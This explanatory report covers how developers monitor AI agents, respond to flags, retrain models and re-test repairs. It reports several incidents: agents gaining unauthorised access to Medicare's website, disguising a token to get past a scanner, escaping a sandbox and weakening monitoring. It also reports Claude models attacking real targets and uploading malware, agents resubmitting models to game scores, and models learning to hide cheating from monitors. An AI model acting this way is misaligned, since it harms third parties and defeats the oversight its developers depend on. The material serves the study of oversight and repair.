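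Preventing the escape itself depends on containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company cuts its most advanced training off from the live internet and has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. The company keeps the monitors in case a barrier fails.

### Access to Medicare, and a search of old records

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to compile publicly available figures on medical spending. When the site blocked one route, the agent tried another. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September, about three months after the access.

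Arora argues that a monitor should treat it as a warning sign when an agent tries again after being refused permission. OpenAI's long-running model also did this when it disguised an access token that a scanner had blocked. But agents also retry for innocent reasons, such as a broken link or a slow page, so a monitor that flagged every retry would produce many false alarms. It would have to distinguish a refusal of permission from an ordinary error.

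OpenAI has also been searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of old records for other incidents. The Indian Express reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day, even with AI models doing much of the sifting. One day of searching costs more than METR spent on AI models to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Finding old cases is expensive partly because nobody flagged them when they happened, so the search has to cover everything.

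OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these warnings may be unnecessary, but a false one takes fairly little effort to deal with. An organisation can check its records, change its passwords and find out whether anything went wrong. If OpenAI waited until it had confirmed each case, the affected organisations would remain exposed for longer.

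### The Tumbler Ridge account

A false warning can do much more damage when it is about a person. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, and that the company had banned it without telling the police. This case concerns a user's conduct rather than wrongdoing by the AI system, but the flag went through the same steps as any other.

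The automated system quickly flagged messages describing gun violence, and people soon reviewed them. Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) summarises press reports that about a dozen employees discussed the account and some wanted to notify the authorities. OpenAI decided that the messages did not meet its threshold for a referral, which it described to 1130 NewsRadio as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Lethbridge Herald (2026) quotes the police as saying that OpenAI contacted them after the shootings.

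The threshold depended on both whether the danger was real and whether it was close. It is easy to confuse a close danger with an urgent decision. A danger can be months away while the decision about it is urgent, if the chance to act is about to disappear. When OpenAI banned the account, it also cut off its best source of further evidence. Letting a flag wait can be sensible if someone keeps watching, as with the videos that might spread. But a banned account could produce no later message showing that the risk had become imminent, so the decision in June was close to final.

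There are good reasons for a strict threshold. People write violent fiction, describe frightening thoughts or say things in anger that they will never do. A police visit could frighten or endanger them, and others might stop confiding in a chatbot when talking would help. Attacks are also very rare. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent messages in a year, and five of those users later attack someone. Referring every account would report 1,999 other people for each attacker. If reviewers could narrow the group to 200 people, including four of the five attackers, that would fall to 49. Nobody can say from one case how well real reviewers would do.

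Requiring a credible risk deals with much of this objection, because it excludes fiction and passing anger. Requiring the risk to be imminent as well would also exclude a serious plan for next winter. A company could require credibility but not imminence, perhaps asking for stronger evidence when the possible harm is smaller. It would still make mistakes, but it would not dismiss a danger just because it was months away.

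OpenAI changed its policy and said in late February that the new rules would have led it to refer the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Like the replay of the Hugging Face incident, this is a company's claim about a case whose outcome it already knew. It is fairly easy to write a rule that catches one known attacker, but much harder to keep that rule from also reporting large numbers of harmless people. No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

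CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, argues that Parliament has never clearly set out what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. The decision therefore depended on a threshold that OpenAI had set for itself.

### Where the path broke

Four weak points account for most of what went wrong:

- **Coverage.** Monitors were not running on the July evaluations. As of October 2026, OpenAI also had no satisfying explanation for the agents that had weakened its monitoring during routine coding work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).
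- **Detection.** OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, and two months passed before the company discovered the access to Medicare.
- **Human judgment.** OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025, and its on-call staff let an evaluation continue in June 2026. The decision about the Tumbler Ridge account may belong here too, although the staff may have applied the threshold correctly and the threshold itself been wrong.
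- **Notice.** Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI told it, and the Australian government waited about a month after OpenAI's discovery.

More monitoring would have improved coverage and perhaps detection, but it would not have changed what people decided after seeing a warning. Improving those decisions would require other changes, such as giving testers the power to delay a release or showing whoever handles an alert what other teams have already found.

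The known cases are not enough to show that human judgment is the most common cause of failure. When one person raises a flag and another wrongly dismisses it, there is a record of the mistake. A problem that nobody noticed has no such record, so it is far less likely to become a known case. OpenAI also chose much of what the public knows about these cases, and its two accounts of GPT-4o differ on whether anyone had raised doubts before release.

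The decision of 27 June shows that an alert and a human review do not always stop a dangerous run. We cannot estimate from one case how often responders make that mistake, because we would need to know how many similar alerts they handled and how many they judged correctly.

Successes are no easier to generalise from. The September alert shows that OpenAI's system can catch an escape within 15 minutes. But even if that were the only escape, one catch in one attempt would be consistent with a recall anywhere from 5% to 100% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). Recall is even less certain because the monitors may have missed other escapes that nobody has discovered.

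OpenAI's search of its old records may uncover some missed cases and give a better idea of how many there were. However, incidents in which agents gained unauthorised access prompted that search, and a model that flatters its users or discourages carers from claiming leaves no unauthorised login for investigators to find. In the GPT-4o case, testers and users noticed that something was wrong.

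## Retraining and re-testing after a flag

When a reviewer confirms that a flag marks a real problem, the developer has to stop it and check that it won't return. A full repair has seven steps: reproduce the behaviour, search old records for other cases, decide what was wrong, choose a remedy, test the remedy, return the system to limited use, and keep monitoring it.

### Reproducing the behaviour

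A single record shows what a system did once, but not what prompted it or how often it would do it again. Anthropic looked into both questions after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In its assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic describes restarting the models from chosen points in the records and editing the evidence in front of them to see whether they acted differently. It studied three models in depth:

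- Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public store of Python programs, while claiming that everything around it was simulated. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
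- An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck.

These results suggest that the models need different fixes. Clearer instructions about permission might have stopped Opus 4.7 but probably not Mythos 5. Without the reruns, the research model would have looked safer than it was.

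Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. A developer can use such rates as a baseline for judging a fix. However, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

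A benefits agency could restart the carer's conversation 100 times from just before the third warning about penalties, then another 100 times with every mention of her caring role removed. If the assistant repeated the warning in 70 runs of the original and 20 of the edited version, the agency would know that the fault was related to carers.

### Searching old records

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in those runs in August 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A low-compute first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for a Claude model to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

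Finding all four known cases again is encouraging, but the search's recall could still be as low as 47% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). The known cases probably also influenced what the search looked for, which would make them easier to find than others.

The quick scan worked because a model that reaches the internet leaves addresses in the record, whereas discouraging someone from claiming benefits leaves no such trace. The benefits agency could start by reviewing abandoned claims, but it would miss people who never started a claim because of the assistant's replies.

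### Deciding what was wrong

A developer can fix the wrong thing if it misidentifies the principle at stake. In one conversation that Sheahan's search found, the assistant guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter, and they didn't. Sheahan reports that the user's aim broke no usage policy, and that the assistant's fault was claiming more confidence than it had. A reviewer who objected instead to evading the filter might have the assistant trained to refuse such requests, which would leave it just as overconfident about everything else.

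The assistant can wrong more than one person in the same case. The user's growing anxiety led the search to the advice on making a girl cry, but the rule that the assistant broke protects the girl. More soothing advice might have cheered up the user without helping the girl.

A diagnosis can also change with further study. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased, interpreting the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Operational failures mainly require better isolation from the internet, but biased reasoning also requires changes to training. Anthropic found no single cause in its training data, but adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which may partly explain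 why its newer models do better.

### Choosing a remedy

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the cause. They recommend that developers prepare a range of restrictions in advance. A developer can limit who uses a model, how often, for what purposes and with which features, or shut it down. The paper is mainly about catastrophic risks, but most of these measures also suit smaller harms.

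| Remedy | For the benefits assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users or uses | Send carers to human advisers | Carers may wait longer |
| Narrow its permissions | Stop it from closing unfinished claims | Its replies stay the same |
| Add an instruction | Tell it to explain the entitlement first | It may not always comply |
| Filter its output | Block replies that mention penalties first | Other discouraging replies get through |
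| Roll back | Restore last month's version | Older faults return |
| Retrain | Train it on better replies | It takes longer and can create new faults |
| Shut down | Withdraw the assistant | Everyone loses the service |

An agency can combine these responses, for example by sending carers to human advisers today, adding an instruction tomorrow and retraining the assistant over the following month. OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt and then rolling back the model. A rollback does not help if the earlier version has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing earlier versions when a developer cannot tell whether they have it too.

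Restrictions become harder to impose as more people depend on a system. For example, a benefits agency that had dismissed its human advisers could not send carers to them if its AI system were restricted. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, when few other products relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange substitutes for critical customers and settle refund terms before anything goes wrong.

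### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI followed most of these steps when it repaired its long-running model, which had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Some OpenAI staff were using the model under monitoring. OpenAI paused access after the sandbox escape and the disguised access token described earlier, and published its account of the repair on 20 July 2026.

OpenAI built tests from incidents and tried to make them match real use, including the length of the tasks. It reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. If the new trajectory monitor pauses a session because of a false alarm, the user can let the work continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting long sessions.

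When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught more misconduct but still missed some that OpenAI judged low-severity. The misses included the command to kill every process and a case in which the model started a second coding agent with the approval prompts switched off, for no reason. In another missed case, the model logged in to other machines assigned to its user and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees.

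OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in use, and it restored limited access. But it does not say how many situations it replayed, what share of the misconduct the safeguards caught, or how often they interrupted harmless work. With a small set of replays, recall would be uncertain even if the result looked good. If the safeguards had caught the misconduct in 17 of 20 replays, their true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less. Each adjustment could let more misconduct through, and the company might not notice unless it repeats the test.

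In thezvi, a newsletter about AI, Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model but objects that the repair mostly catches bad attempts and does little about the model's motive. He doubts that the model broke its restrictions because it had forgotten them. The evidence partly supports him. Forgetting could explain why the model posted its results to GitHub, since the benchmark's instructions told it to and it may have lost track of the user's instruction to use only Slack. But forgetting cannot explain why it disguised the token, because it stated in its reasoning and to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

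Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI never explained why its earlier system caught the misconduct only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody expects. The Hugging Face breach strengthens this complaint. On the day OpenAI published its account, it found evidence that its agents had carried out the breach during evaluations with no such monitors running. A developer that fixes a behaviour in one use of its models needs to ask where else it could occur.

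### Letting AI agents do the repair

AI agents can now carry out some of the retraining. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) with little human help. In a later, larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents repair ten kinds of failure. These included deception and three that most developers' monitors do not look for: sycophancy, social bias and privacy violations.

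For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five tests. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

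(new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every test. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps would score 43%, and one that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

Chen and colleagues also kept one test hidden from the agents, and for all ten failures the top-ranked method beat the original model on it. The repairs worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all audits in which another AI model generated new situations.

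For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that agents have better ideas, but it does show that they can search through many possible repairs cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent.

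In a more demanding trial, Claude Sonnet 5 received an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, training on about 2,400 examples had brought the early version of Opus to 65% on an alignment audit covering all ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The repairs had side effects that the study's check for lost abilities could miss. The check rejected a method only if a result fell clearly below the original model's, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every repair passed the check. An agency might stop its assistant from discouraging carers and then find that it now ignored requests for a reply in large print.

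The failures also had to be fairly common. Chen and colleagues chose tests on which the original model scored below 0.9, so a fault that appeared in 2% of runs would usually not have qualified. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when no test exists. Somebody would first have to notice that the benefits assistant discouraged carers and then write several tests for that behaviour.

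### Hazards of training on flags

Flagged cases are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the agency retrains its assistant on 500 conversations that put carers off, each paired with a better reply that leaves out the penalties. The assistant might learn never to mention penalties, and someone who failed to report a second job could then be fined without having been warned. The training data should also include conversations where a warning was right, and ordinary ones. Repairing one fault can also worsen another. In the trial on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests.

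A developer that trains and tests on the same cases cannot tell whether the repair works more widely. Suppose the assistant discouraged 20% of carers and 20% of pensioners before the repair. If the agency trained and tested it only on carers' conversations, it might see the carers' rate fall to 1% and conclude that the repair had worked, even though the pensioners' rate had fallen only to 18%. The agency would discover this only by testing on pensioners. Chen and colleagues found that when agents improved a model on only one test, the repair did not generalise. OpenAI does not say whether the situations in its replay were separate from those that had guided its new safeguards.

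Rewarding a model for not being flagged can also teach it to hide its misconduct, as OpenAI found in 2025. Suppose 100 training runs earn a high reward by cheating. In 90 of them the model states its plan and the monitor flags it, and in the other 10 the plan stays hidden. If the developer penalises the 90, only hidden cheating still earns a high reward. Discarding the 90 has a similar effect, because the only cheating left for the model to learn from is hidden.

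OpenAI therefore leaves the reward of flagged runs unchanged. Training would still reward cheating in all 100 runs in the example, so the developer has to remove the reward at its source, for instance by closing the loophole in the task. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misconduct.

Developers sometimes accidentally break their own rule against grading models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which OpenAI did this. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built an automatic check for it, and concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably small. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed three models' reasoning to grading in 8% of training episodes.

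If the benefits agency rewarded its assistant for avoiding flags, the assistant might replace "penalties" with "serious consequences" and discourage just as many people. The agency should have at least one measure of discouragement that it doesn't use in training, such as the share of eligible people who go on to apply.

### How many tests a repair needs

If a fault occurred in 2% of runs, 150 runs without a failure may look like proof that the repair worked. But if the repair had changed nothing, the chance of 150 clean runs would still be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. More generally, after n clean runs, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

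(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives a p of about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 2% |
| 1,500 | about 0.2% |
| 15,000 | about 0.02% |

Even a rate of 0.2% would affect 2,000 of every million conversations. A single failure in the 1,500 runs would raise the limit to about 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the developer tests one repair once. If it tested 20 ineffective repairs with 150 runs each, at least one would pass every run about 63% of the time. Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study exploited chance in this way. Anthropic's monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the cheating methods became a reported result, but a developer that tries many repairs should still retest the repair it chooses on new cases.

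The runs must also vary as much as real use does. Repeating one carer's conversation 1,500 times shows only how the assistant handles that conversation. Even if the assistant perfectly handled ten different situations in the agency's tests, it could still fail in up to 26% of similar ones. When a problem takes many forms, testing more situations is usually more useful than repeating the same one.

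### Planned changes to medical AI

Developers of AI systems mostly decide how to test a repair after something has gone wrong, when they are also under pressure to restore the service. Makers of medical AI in the United States can decide this in advance. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, explains what they should submit in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and it issued a newer version in August 2025.

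The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the device, and the likely benefits and risks. According to the 2024 text, the manufacturer should keep the test data separate from the training data and set the passing standard in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and leave the device unchanged. It may test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. The FDA expects the manufacturer to keep monitoring the device after release.

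The manufacturer also compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, to guard against gradual decline. If each update were allowed to be 2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could all pass and together lower accuracy by 10 points.

The FDA does not need to review a change that follows the authorised plan, but a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. A repair for an unanticipated ethical issue would usually fall outside the plan, since nobody could have described it in advance. The agency running the benefits assistant could still adopt the parts of such a plan that do not depend on knowing the fault, such as how many tests a repair must pass, who will hold the test cases, and how much worse the assistant may become at other tasks. Deciding these now would prevent anyone from lowering the standard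 later to get a popular service running again.

### Returning to use

A system that has passed its tests can return to a small group of users first. Suppose the agency sends 5,000 conversations to the repaired assistant, and the monitor catches 70% of discouraging replies. If the assistant still discouraged 0.2% of applicants, the monitor would flag about seven of the 10 or so cases. If it flagged none, the agency could estimate that the failure rate was below roughly 0.09%, provided the monitor still caught at least 70% of discouraging replies.

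That condition may not hold, because a repair can change how the remaining failures look. Anthropic also tested its monitors on its incidents, and its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, newer monitors that read models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. After a repair, a developer should therefore compare the monitor's flags with a random audit and with evidence that does not come from the model, such as network records or applications received.

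O'Brien and colleagues want strict standards for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, including extensive tests that ideally involve outsiders. They also recommend a review of why the problem happened and what the organisation missed.

### Who decides that a model should change

Many ethical flags remain disputed after careful review, because reviewers disagree about what counts as wrong. Some caseworkers may think the benefits assistant should warn people firmly about penalties, since a false claim can leave a family in debt. Former applicants may think the same warning frightens away honest people. Tests cannot settle this disagreement, because someone has to decide what the assistant should do before anyone can write a test.

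In practice, the developer often makes the decision. Sheahan suggests that the cases AI models find could reveal gaps in OpenAI's Model Spec, but OpenAI would still decide how to fill them. A company has a reason to favour changes that please its customer, which here is the agency rather than the applicant. The agency understands benefits law better than the developer does, but it may want fewer claims.

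Pausing a system and changing it permanently need not require the same authority. O'Brien and colleagues describe how any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop the line. They also describe Covid-19 vaccine trials, which a company or an independent safety board could pause after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. The benefits agency could likewise let any caseworker send carers to human advisers for a day, but leave the decision about retraining to a panel that included carers and someone independent of the agency.

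The choice of remedy should also depend on how widely it applies. An instruction affects one agency's assistant, and the agency can remove it the next day. Retraining a model that a hundred organisations use would impose one side's view on all of their users, most of whom would never learn of the disagreement. In a disputed case, the agency could start with the instruction, publish its reasons and the objections, and measure whether more eligible people apply and whether more of them are penalised.

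Waiting for broad agreement can leave a problem in place when the system treats only a few people badly. If most applicants find the warnings useful and only exhausted carers give up, a majority vote would leave the assistant unchanged. The panel should ask how badly the warnings affect those carers, and whether protecting them would make things much worse for the others. The assistant could explain the entitlement first and still warn everyone about penalties.
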